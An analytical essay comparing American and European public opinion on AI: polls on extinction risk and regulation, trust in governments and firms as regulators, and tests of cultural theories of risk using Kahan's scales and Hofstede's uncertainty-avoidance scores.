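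It is easy to say that leadership in AI matters when the question involves no trade-off. In the Politico poll, 43% of Americans would accept falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would take risks to stay ahead, Sputnik reports. Public First asked the British a similar question in 2024. According to Dupont and colleagues, 43% preferred responsible development even if countries like China took the lead, while 39% wanted the United Kingdom to stay at the technological frontier.

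The two results are close, even though Americans have more to lose by slowing down because most of the leading companies are in the United States. The polls were two years apart and worded differently, so the close match is partly luck, but nothing in them suggests that Americans are more eager than Britons to win regardless of the consequences.

Many Americans don't believe their country leads in AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36% thought China was ahead, and the rest mostly called the two equal or weren't sure. Public First seems to have found the opposite in a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. *People around the world see a winner on AI* reports that just over half of Americans regarded the United States as the dominant AI power, while people in France, Canada and the United Kingdom were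 more likely to name China.

Pew's extra answer options can't fully explain this contradiction, because only a quarter of the Americans who named one of the two countries chose the United States. Perhaps "dominant" made people think of famous companies and their wealth, while "more advanced" made them think of the technology itself. A politician could cite a poll to support either claim about what Americans believe.

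### How many people think AI could destroy humanity?

The answer ranges from about an eighth of the public to about three quarters, depending on the poll.

| Poll | What people said | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | High-level machine intelligence will be "extremely bad", with possible human extinction | 12 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | There is more than a 10% chance that superintelligence will cause extinction within 100 years | 24 |
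| United States, March 2025 | They are concerned that AI could end the human race | 37 |
| United States, September 2026 (Politico) | There is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63 |
| United States, September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | They are concerned about a threat to human survival | 73 |

The 2018 figure comes from Zhang and Dafoe, the 2024 figure from Dupont and colleagues, and the March 2025 figure from a YouGov poll that the Future of Life Institute cites. The latest is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

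The polls in the table asked different questions, so they don't show a sixfold rise in fear. In 2018, people had to choose the single outcome they most expected, so someone who thought extinction possible but unlikely would have chosen a milder answer. The same person could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned. "Moderate risk" is vaguer still, since one person may mean a 2% chance and another 40%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes this risk assessment as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is closer to what people said.

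Asking for a percentage doesn't guarantee a considered answer either. In the British survey, 38% thought a superintelligent AI would seek to destroy human civilization, but 24% gave AI more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a century. Some people may have believed that such an AI would try and fail, or that nobody would build it within that period. But the share who gave climate change more than a 10% chance was 10 points higher, which suggests that many people use such numbers to express how worrying a problem seems.

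Some of the increase is nevertheless real. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares American answers from 2023 and 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Americans' concern about extinction once had little to do with politics but now differs by ideology, as their views on AI in general have begun to.

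The September 2026 results may also reflect the news. Public First interviewed Americans for Politico from September 13 to 15, the same week that two Anthropic employees publicly gave a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, according to Sputnik. In the poll, 17% considered the destruction of humanity almost certain, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one and 7% saw none. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same series of warnings, so British results from that month could be inflated too. If the warnings had a large but temporary effect, polls taken in a quieter month should show less concern.

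Commenting on Quinnipiac's poll, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about human extinction.

### Do continental Europeans think differently?

Evidence from continental Europe is by far the weakest part of the comparison, because polls there mostly concern AI in general. YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence* asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain whether regulating AI or developing it should take priority, but their answers reveal little about their views on superintelligence. Someone who wants strict rules for AI in hiring, for example, may have no opinion on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

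Similar shares of the French and American publics see a risk of human extinction from advanced AI. Public First polled six Western countries for Politico in September 2026. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that 62.3% of the French saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, and that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to agree. The American figure was 63%. This comparison is better than most because the same company polled both countries for the same client in the same month and asked about the same outcome.

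The French were 15 points less worried than Americans about AI in daily life in Pew's 2025 survey, but the gap is less than one point on the question of AI destroying humanity. French people can apparently feel relaxed about the AI they use and still take the danger of future AI seriously. Germany is among the less worried countries on both questions. Spain is among the less worried on the destruction of humanity and in YouGov's results on AI in general.

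The polls don't show a transatlantic difference over AGI. Britons and Americans give similar answers about banning superintelligence and about trading leadership for safety, and the French are as worried as Americans about extinction. Germans and Spaniards seem less worried that AI could destroy humanity, but that doesn't mean they are keener to build AGI. They may doubt that AGI will work, or have heard less of a debate that Americans have largely conducted in English. There is too little evidence to guess what people think in Italy, Poland and the smaller EU members.

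## What rules do the two publics want, and whom do they trust to make them?

In 2017, the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked almost 28,000 people whether they agreed that robots and AI require careful management. Zhang and Dafoe put nearly the same statement to Americans in 2018. In early 2023, a team from several American universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, put it to both publics in the same survey. *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, reports that 4,000 Americans and 9,350 people in the United Kingdom and nine EU countries took part.

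| Survey | Agree (%) | Totally agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2017 | 88 | 53 |
| United States, 2018 | 83 | 52 |
| Europe (ten countries), 2023 | 92 | 68 |
| United States, 2023 | 91 | 71 |

Even the small early gap arose because more Americans had no opinion. In the first two surveys, 12% of Americans and 5% of EU residents didn't know, while similar shares disagreed (6% and 7%). Most of the later American rise probably came from the same group, because the share who didn't know had fallen by six points by 2023. The European question's mention of robots is unlikely to matter. The 2018 survey randomly varied whether Americans read about AI, robots or both, and the Centre for the Governance of AI found no detectable difference in their answers.

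Legislators can learn little from the 91% or 92% agreement, because the statement doesn't specify who should manage AI, what they should require or what anyone should give up for it. Few people would oppose careful management. A company that wants to write its own safety policy could agree with the statement, and so could a campaigner who wants the state to license every large model. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the wording encourages people to agree, but they argue, reasonably, that the increase is still meaningful because the wording stayed the same.

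Agreement with the statement also doesn't match how worried people are about AI. In 2017, 75% of Swedes totally agreed with it, compared with 40% of Italians. But in Pew's 2025 survey, 50% of Italians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 31% of Swedes. The surveys are eight years apart, but the contrast suggests that many Swedes were expressing a general belief in good administration rather than fear of the technology.

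Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar result with a blunter statement. In December 2025, they asked online panels in seven countries how far respondents agreed that AI requires regulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the average was 5.54 in the United Kingdom, 5.40 in the United States and 5.30 in Germany. The gaps between Americans and the other two publics are less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the American answers, so they are much smaller than the differences among Americans.

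### What happens when regulation has a cost?

Support for rules is more informative when people have to give something up for them. YouGov's 2025 study of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain made people choose between regulation and development. Majorities in all seven countries, from 55% to 73%, thought it more important for governments to regulate AI effectively, even if this slowed development. Between 11% and 20% thought it more important that AI could develop freely, even if the industry was less regulated. European leaders had called for lighter regulation at a summit in Paris that February, which put them at odds with their voters on this point.

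The closest American equivalent is a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted the fastest possible development, even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

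Gallup found more support for regulation among Americans than YouGov found in any of the seven EU countries, but Gallup's question was more favorable to rules in at least three ways. It asked about "maintaining" rules, which suggests that the country already has them and could lose them. It linked the rules to safety and data security, which almost everybody likes, and the alternative it offered was developing AI "as quickly as possible", a more extreme position than letting it develop freely. Gallup also recruits its panel by random sampling, while YouGov relies on volunteers.

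In all eight countries, most people said they would accept slower development in return for rules, and no more than a fifth took the opposite view. In the United States, 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents favored keeping the rules. Because the sponsor has an interest in American leadership, it is unlikely to have sought this result.

Many of the same Americans want their country to stay ahead. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, based on a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, finds that voters still chose rules even if that meant losing the American lead. In the Politico poll of September 2026, however, Americans chose safety over staying ahead by only 43% to 37%. Their preference for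 rules seems firm if the result is some delay, but weaker if it is losing to a rival.

### How much more regulation do Americans want?

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. Those in favor included 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents, as well as 57% of people who said they love the technology. Navigator is a polling project that advises progressives, so a second source is useful.

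The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports on a University of Pennsylvania survey from February and March 2026. In it, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Even among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said "too little". When the center repeated the question in June and July, 68% of all respondents said "too little", an increase small enough to be due to chance. That included 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans.

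The two-thirds figure is fairly dependable because the two polls agree closely despite their different wording and sponsors. In all 50 states, more people worry that AI regulation will be too weak than that it will be too strict, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarized in dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*.

None of this shows that Americans want stricter rules than Europeans do. Answers like "more" and "too little" are relative to the law already in force, so a German who is content with the AI Act may want much stricter rules than an American who asks for more.

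People who want more regulation don't necessarily want a ban, though many would choose one over no rules. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two options at a time (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only options were a temporary ban and no rules, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no rules.

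The same thing happened with data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Support for banning them locally was 57%, but it fell to 38% when the AI Policy Institute offered safety standards as an alternative. Some opponents evidently want control over AI and will accept whichever form is available. Opposition to local data centers is also growing faster than demand for regulation. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, well beyond what chance could explain.

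Americans tend to want the federal government to lead on AI regulation, but most would also let states make rules. Annenberg found that 52% would give the lead to the federal government and 15% to the states, with a third unsure. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating AI.

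### What kind of rules do people choose?

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment on the design of AI rules, which they described to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with about 2,000 in each country. They used a conjoint experiment, a method for measuring how much each feature of a proposal matters by varying several features at once. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare, and picked one from each pair. The computer randomly assigned three features to every proposal:

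- its purpose, which was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation in AI;
- its makers, who were either government authorities or technology firms;
- its level, which was either national or international.

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals with a safety purpose 12 percentage points more often than those with an innovation purpose, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. Because the proposals' features were assigned at random, the safety purpose itself must have caused this difference, at least on average. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

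The 12 points understate how often safety wins a direct contest. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the purpose could not affect the choice and each proposal won half the time on average. If *q* is the share of people who chose safety when the two proposals differed in purpose, then:

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *q* = 0.56

This gives a *q* of about 0.6. A clear majority preferred safety, but a much smaller one than the nine to one that Gallup found among Americans with an opinion. This is partly because people had two other features to weigh and many weren't reading closely. In the United States, 43.5% failed a check on whether they had read an instruction, though the check was demanding and the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left those people out. The alternatives were also milder, since a proposal to strengthen innovation was still a form of regulation,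 whereas Gallup's alternative was to cut rules for the sake of speed.

Americans, Britons and Germans all preferred safety to innovation, and more strongly than people in the other four countries. All three publics also preferred that governments, rather than technology firms, make the rules. Britons and Germans favored international over national regulation, while Americans had no clear preference. This may be because the United States has the most powerful AI companies, which international rules would particularly limit. People in China, the other leading AI power, preferred national rules.

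Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach is closest to what people want and that the American reliance on innovation and self-regulation is furthest from it, even among Americans. Their safety result supports this, but the EU's approach matches their other results less closely. In the workplace setting, for example, people were indifferent between governments and firms. People also judged short labels without seeing what a law would require or cost. The AI Act applies only to the EU's own market, so it is probably not the "international" regulation that people had in mind. None of the three settings covered the training of frontier models, about which people may have different preferences.

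The experiment may also help explain why governments don't simply follow the polls. Legislators and senior officials mostly have high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. People with all three cared less about safety relative to innovation than people with none of them, by about 8.5 points, and leaned more toward government authority. The comparison pools all seven countries, so it can't show whether the divide is wider in the United States or in Europe.

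A survey by researchers at RAND, an American research organization, deals more directly with advanced AI. In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave the highest score and 78% gave at least a 6. Oversight by a "responsible" entity, like careful management, is hard to oppose.

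When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, people most often chose "none of the above". More than half of those who did choose someone picked a partnership, either among several countries or between government and business. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that people trusted nobody on the list. The question was also about who should run the systems, and someone who wants a partnership to run them may still want the government to write the rules.

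Americans who rated monitoring as more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, while those who worried more about China leading in AI leaned toward the US government or private firms. Concern about rivals may explain why Americans seem friendlier to cooperation here than in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, since "multinational partnership" suggests working with friends, while "international level" could include rivals. Gallup also found support for working with friendly countries. When it asked how the United States should develop AI, 42% favored working with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with only the closest allies, and 14% alone.

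When Americans have to pick one, they prefer the government to companies as the maker of AI rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, they chose government-led over company-led safety standards by 62% to 24%, and mandatory government review of the most capable models over voluntary review by 65% to 22%. When Gallup let people choose more than one answer, 54% said the government should make rules, 53% said companies should make rules together, and only 16% said each company should make its own. More people wanted independent experts (72%) to run safety tests before release than wanted the government (48%) or the companies themselves (37%) to do it.

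### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Pew's 2025 survey asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. According to Poushter and colleagues, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Across the nine EU members surveyed, a median of 54% trusted the EU. About seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands did, but only about four in ten in Greece and Italy.

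Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not. About as many trusted the EU to do so, with 43% trusting it and 40% not. Many of them can't have known much about EU law, so some of that trust may reflect only a favorable impression of Europe. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that Americans reject European-style regulation on principle.

Among the nine EU members, Italy and Greece trusted the EU least and had the largest shares of people who were mainly concerned about AI. Germany, one of the two most trusting, had the smallest share. The pattern was similar within countries. In Greece, 62% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. This is consistent with regulation itself making people calmer.

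That explanation is appealing but unproven, because people's trust in the EU to regulate AI largely reflects their opinion of the EU in general. In Poland, 61% of people with a favorable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavorable view. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to do so, compared with 78% of everyone else. Greeks may distrust the EU because of the debt crisis and worry about AI because they fear for their jobs, without either feeling causing the other.

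Party loyalty affects trust in the United States too. In 2025, with Donald Trump as president, 54% of Republicans trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Pew has also asked Americans how much confidence they have in the government to regulate AI and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the shares with little or no confidence:

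| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| Government to regulate AI | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| Companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| Companies to use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

The 2026 figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which reports a February survey of 5,119 adults. Between the two surveys, Trump replaced Joe Biden, a Democrat, and Republicans became the party with more confidence in the government. Democrats' confidence fell 20 points, while Republicans' rose 9. Answers about the government's competence with AI therefore reflect, in large part, people's views of the president.

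The 47% who distrusted their country in 2025 and the 67% without confidence in its government in 2026 were answering different questions, so the gap doesn't show a collapse within a year. On the confidence question, the figure was already 62% in 2024. People probably find it easier to express some "trust" in their country than "confidence" in its government.

Americans thus want more regulation from a government that most of them don't expect to regulate well. A low opinion of the government can lead people to think it has done too little, as seems to be true of many Democrats now. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government had no significant effect on whether people wanted AI regulated, but that people who trusted government more had a stronger preference for public authorities over firms as regulators.

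Distrust of government may also explain why Americans favor independent experts. When Navigator asked people to name the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% included experts outside both government and industry. A new federal agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, came next at 33%. AI companies and an international organization each got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. Experts can advise and test, but they can't fine a company or stop a release unless the government gives them that power by law.

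### Do people trust AI companies more?

Americans have long doubted their government more than technology companies on AI. In the 2018 survey, people rated their confidence in various bodies to manage AI in the public interest, from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). Technology companies averaged 1.33 and the federal government 1.05, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI. Facebook scored lower than both, at 0.91. Pew's 2026 figures show the same order, with 59% lacking confidence in companies and 67% in the government.

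Most Americans have little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, and Gallup (2026) finds that this trust slipped again in 2026, though it remains above some earlier levels. Trust in AI itself stayed low and largely unchanged between 2025 and 2026, even though the share of adults who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% to 68%, according to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026).

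British opinion is similarly unfavorable. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the big AI companies. This figure is only roughly comparable to Pew's 59%, which measures a lack of confidence rather than dislike. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Euronews, 2026) describes American and European distrust of both AI and the executives who promote it.

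People who distrust both companies and governments can still rank them differently for different jobs. Americans have slightly more confidence in companies to behave responsibly than in the government to regulate effectively, yet they prefer by more than two to one that the government lead on safety standards. The most likely reason is that they see a conflict of interest when companies set their own standards, and would accept a clumsy regulator to avoid it.

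## Do cultural values explain the differences?

Americans worry more about AI than most continental Europeans do, but the two publics want much the same from regulation. An explanation based on cultural values must account for both facts. Scholars have proposed several such theories precise enough to test.

### What would each way of life fear in AGI?

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky began with the fact that nobody can worry about every danger. They proposed that people pick out the dangers that threaten their preferred way of organizing society, an idea known as the cultural theory of risk. A review in The New York Review of Books repeats one of their examples, a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but worried mainly about barrenness, bronchitis and lightning.

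The theory combines two dimensions to describe four ways of life. "Group" is how far people live as members of a bounded group that makes decisions together. "Grid" is how many rules govern what people may do according to their rank, sex, age or occupation. The table follows *Pollution as Moral Coercion* (Wildavsky, 1982) and an article Wildavsky wrote with Adam Wildavsky for Econlib, an economics website. The last column extends the theory to AGI, which neither text discusses.

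| Way of life | Group | Grid | View of new technology | Likely fear about AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Strong | Many rules | Good, if official experts approve it | It escapes official control or helps criminals |
| Individualism | Weak | Few rules | An opportunity | A ban, or a single winner that ends competition |
| Egalitarianism | Strong | Few rules | A tool of big, unequal organizations | A few rich companies cause an irreversible catastrophe |
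| Fatalism | Weak | Many rules | Something to put up with | None in particular, since nobody can stop it |

Wildavsky's theory implies that egalitarians should be the most alarmed by frontier AI. He argued that egalitarian groups have trouble staying together because they reject authority, and that a shared outside threat helps. A moderate threat is not enough, because people can repair a broken machine or replace a faulty technology without changing society. A threat to human life seems to demand radical change. Warnings that a few companies may cause human extinction closely fit this description.

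The warnings could still be right. Wildavsky treated much of the alarm about pollution as a political weapon, and The New York Review of Books objected that some pollution is real. It cited a 1978 British government report that estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident at a gas plant on the Thames killing more than 1,500 people. People living nearby had reason to be scared whatever their culture. Likewise, the theory may explain who is quickest to believe a warning about AGI, but we can't use it to decide whether the warning is right.

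Predicting the attitudes of whole countries from the theory is also hard. Wildavsky considered whether some nations are more risk-averse than others, but set the idea aside because people throughout the West disagree so sharply with their compatriots. The same person may also fear one danger and ignore another. The Econlib article describes a study in which egalitarians feared technology far more than crime and other social deviance, while individualists were relaxed about both but greatly feared war, which stops trade and leads to conscription. Countries can be just as selective. In *Citizens at Risk*, Jasanoff (2002) observed that Americans worried about tiny traces of chemicals in food but were fairly untroubled by the ecological concerns about biotechnology raised in Europe.

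Predicting a national difference requires an assumption about how common each way of life is in each country. If the United States has more individualists, Americans should be less afraid of AI than Europeans, and they aren't. But Douglas and Wildavsky titled one of their chapters "America is a Border Country", using "border" to mean protest groups outside the institutions that hold power. They thought the border was alarmed while the center was complacent. On that view, widespread American alarm about AI is unsurprising. Because the theory can fit either result, it can't explain the one observed unless someone measures how many egalitarians and individualists each country has.

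### How Dan Kahan turned the theory into a survey

Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, was the first to try to measure people's cultural values, using surveys in San Francisco and Oakland. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes two faults in the resulting scales. Answers to the statements on a scale were often poorly correlated, so it was doubtful that they measured a single value. Each way of life also had its own scale, so one person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory doesn't clearly predict what such a person will fear.

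Kahan, a law professor at Yale, calls his version cultural cognition. It replaces Dake's scales with two, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, so that everyone has a single position on each. People place themselves by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "the government interferes too much in everyday life" or "society would be better off if wealth were more equal".

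The usual test of whether such statements belong together is Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has *k* statements, and the average correlation between any two of them is *r*, then in its standardized form:

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kahan's short scales have six statements each, with Cronbach's alphas of 0.76 for individualism and 0.84 for hierarchy, which most researchers would accept. These alphas imply average correlations between statements of about 0.35 and 0.47. Any one statement is therefore only a rough measure of a person's values, and the scales work because they average several.

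Kahan also changed the explanation of why values affect fears. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold certain fears because those fears help their way of life survive. Critics replied that a belief's usefulness to a way of life can't by itself cause people to hold it. Kahan relies instead on individual psychology, arguing that people take in information about a danger differently depending on what the danger means to people like them.

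Douglas complained that Kahan's statements had an "American feel". Several of them concern welfare cheats, discrimination against whites or the women's movement, and a Swede might understand these differently or not see them as related opinions. Kahan concedes that a translated version would probably perform poorly abroad. He recommends writing new statements for each country, and researchers in Britain have since developed British scales for this reason. But if each country has its own statements, a German's score can't be directly compared with an American's. Kahan also says that cultural cognition concerns conflicts within societies, so comparing nations goes beyond the use he intended. He did use it in a study of 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England, but only to test a way of communicating science.

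Using Kahan's individualism scale to explain attitudes toward regulation poses another problem, because one of its statements is that government regulations are almost always a waste of time and money. If people who agree with that statement also oppose government regulation of AI, the two answers partly express the same opinion.

### Do these values predict what Americans think of AI?

The main test of these ideas on AI took place in spring 2021, before ChatGPT was released. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults online, with quotas for age, gender, race and region, for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). They also surveyed 425 students finishing an AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's program. Most of the students already worked in technology.

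Everyone answered four questions on each of four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and "techno-skepticism", meaning discomfort with new technology and suspicion of the people behind it. The individualism and egalitarianism questions were adapted from Kahan. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". They gave the same ratings for six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, driverless cars and autonomous weapons.

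O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyzed the public's answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked equations at once. Leaving out some detail, theirs were:

benefit = *a* × values + *b* × background + error

support = *c* × values + *d* × background + *e* × benefit + error

"Background" covers age, gender, race, education, income, type of job, place of residence and political orientation. Setting *a* and *c* to zero removes the influence of values, and setting *e* to zero removes the influence of perceived benefit. The table shows the percentage of the variation in people's answers that each version of the model explains.

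| Model | AI should be used | Carefully managed | Regulated by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 47.0 | 23.5 | 20.1 |
| Without cultural values | 46.1 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Without perceived benefit | 77.4 | 22.0 | 19.0 |

Values matter a good deal to people's views on AI management and regulation. Without them, the model explains less than half as much of the variation in those views. Even with every variable included, it leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained.

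Perceived benefit hardly matters for attitudes toward governance, where removing it reduces the model's fit by about one percentage point. It matters much more for attitudes toward use, where about half the total influence of values and background works through whether people expect to benefit. The 77.4% in the table seems to contradict this, since removing a factor from an ordinary regression can't improve the fit. The most likely reason is that the model re-estimates everything else, including the effects of values, when a link is removed. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues advise caution about this outcome because their model fitted it less well.

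If the result holds, persuading Americans that AI is useful would make them more willing to see it used but would not make them want fewer rules. This fits Navigator's later finding that most Americans who love AI still want more regulation of it. However, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured everything in one survey, so they had to assume that perceived benefit causes support and could not test it. Some people may like AI first and then come to believe in its benefits.

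Within the United States, wariness of AI also didn't reliably go with demand for regulation. Older and more conservative Americans were less supportive of both using AI and having the government regulate it, while city dwellers and people with higher incomes were more supportive of both. The technology workers supported using AI more than the public did, by 1.17 points on the five-point scale, yet the two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points. It is therefore less surprising that greater wariness in one country than another doesn't reliably indicate greater demand for regulation.

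The cultural theory of risk had mixed success in predicting attitudes toward AI. Individualists were more supportive of AI, as the theory predicts. Conservatives and older people, though wary of AI in general, were more supportive of it in predictive policing and autonomous weapons, which makes sense if they value order and authority. But egalitarians tended to support AI, even in weapons, although the theory predicts that they would be the most suspicious. Oddly, risk-averse people also tended to support it.

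O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies. Another possibility is that some people agree with almost any statement. Agreeing with any of the individualism or egalitarianism statements raised a respondent's score for that value, so habitual agreers would have scored high on both and then probably agreed that AI should be used. The two values conflicted less among the public than among the technology workers, and much of that difference disappeared when the researchers dropped the least attentive respondents, as one would expect if careless agreement were common. But dropping them barely changed the main results, and habitual agreement can't explain why techno-skeptics, whose scores for techno-skepticism also rose with agreement, were less supportive of AI.

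The survey introduced AI as something that diagnoses skin cancer, blocks spam and helps run warehouses. It had no questions about AGI, so the fears in the table of ways of life remain largely untested. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes toward AI and found AGI almost absent from them too. Only 10.4% of the studies compared countries.

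Later American research also links worry about AI to broader outlooks. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concerns were associated with whether they favored precaution or unrestricted innovation, how much they trusted science, and whether they had used a chatbot. Chatbot use is a matter of experience and can change quickly.

### Do Hofstede's scores predict worry about AI?

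Geert Hofstede's work does allow direct comparisons between countries. He calculated his original uncertainty-avoidance scores from surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973, using three questions:

score = 300 − 30 × (rules) − (leavers) − 40 × (stress)

"Rules" is the average answer (from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement) to whether employees should never break company rules. "Leavers" is the percentage who planned to leave within five years. "Stress" is how often people felt nervous at work (from 1 for always to 5 for never). A country therefore scores high if its employees are tense, respect the rules and expect to stay. Hofstede warned readers not to confuse avoiding uncertainty with avoiding risk.

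Still, AI is new and ambiguous, so it is reasonable to expect more worry in high-scoring countries. The next table compares the scores from Hofstede, Hofstede and Minkov's *Cultures and Organizations* (2010) with the share of people in Pew's 2025 survey who were more concerned than excited about AI. Across the 11 countries, the score averages 69.3 and the share averages 38.5%.

| Country | Score | Concerned (%) | Score minus average | Concern minus average | Product |
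|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 112 | 47 | 42.7 | 8.5 | 361 |
| Poland | 93 | 37 | 23.7 | −1.5 | −37 |
| Spain | 86 | 39 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 8 |
| France | 86 | 35 | 16.7 | −3.5 | −59 |
| Hungary | 82 | 33 | 12.7 | −5.5 | −71 |
| Italy | 75 | 50 | 5.7 | 11.5 | 66 |
| Germany | 65 | 29 | −4.3 | −9.5 | 41 |
| Netherlands | 53 | 34 | −16.3 | −4.5 | 74 |
| United States | 46 | 50 | −23.3 | 11.5 | −267 |
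| United Kingdom | 35 | 39 | −34.3 | 0.5 | −16 |
| Sweden | 29 | 31 | −40.3 | −7.5 | 304 |

The product in the last column is positive when a country is above average on both measures or below average on both. The products add up to 404. To turn this into a correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1, one divides by the square root of the summed squares of the two columns of differences, multiplied together. Those sums are 6,764 for the scores and 549 for concern:

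*r* = 404 / √(6,764 × 549) = 404 / 1,927 ≈ 0.21

The correlation is weakly positive. Squaring it gives 0.04, so uncertainty avoidance accounts for about 4% of the variation in concern between these countries.

With only 11 countries, the 95% range around the correlation runs from about −0.45 to 0.72, which is consistent with no relationship, a strong positive one or a moderate negative one. A correlation would have to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 90 countries to detect one as small as 0.21.

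Single countries also have a large effect on the result. Leaving out Greece reduces the correlation to zero. Leaving out the United States raises it to 0.44, and leaving out the United Kingdom as well, which leaves only the nine EU members, raises it to 0.56. Hofstede's scores might therefore help explain why Greeks worry more than Swedes, although with nine countries even a correlation of 0.56 could easily be due to chance. The scores don't explain the transatlantic difference. Based on the other ten countries, about 34 or 35% of Americans should be mainly concerned, given the US score of 46, but the actual figure was 50%.

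The correlation is 0.36 for people aged 50 and over. For people under 35 it is −0.47, mainly because young Greeks were so relaxed about AI and young Americans so worried. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. But Hofstede's scores describe whole nations, so it is hard to see how a national trait would make older Greeks unusually anxious and younger Greeks unusually calm.

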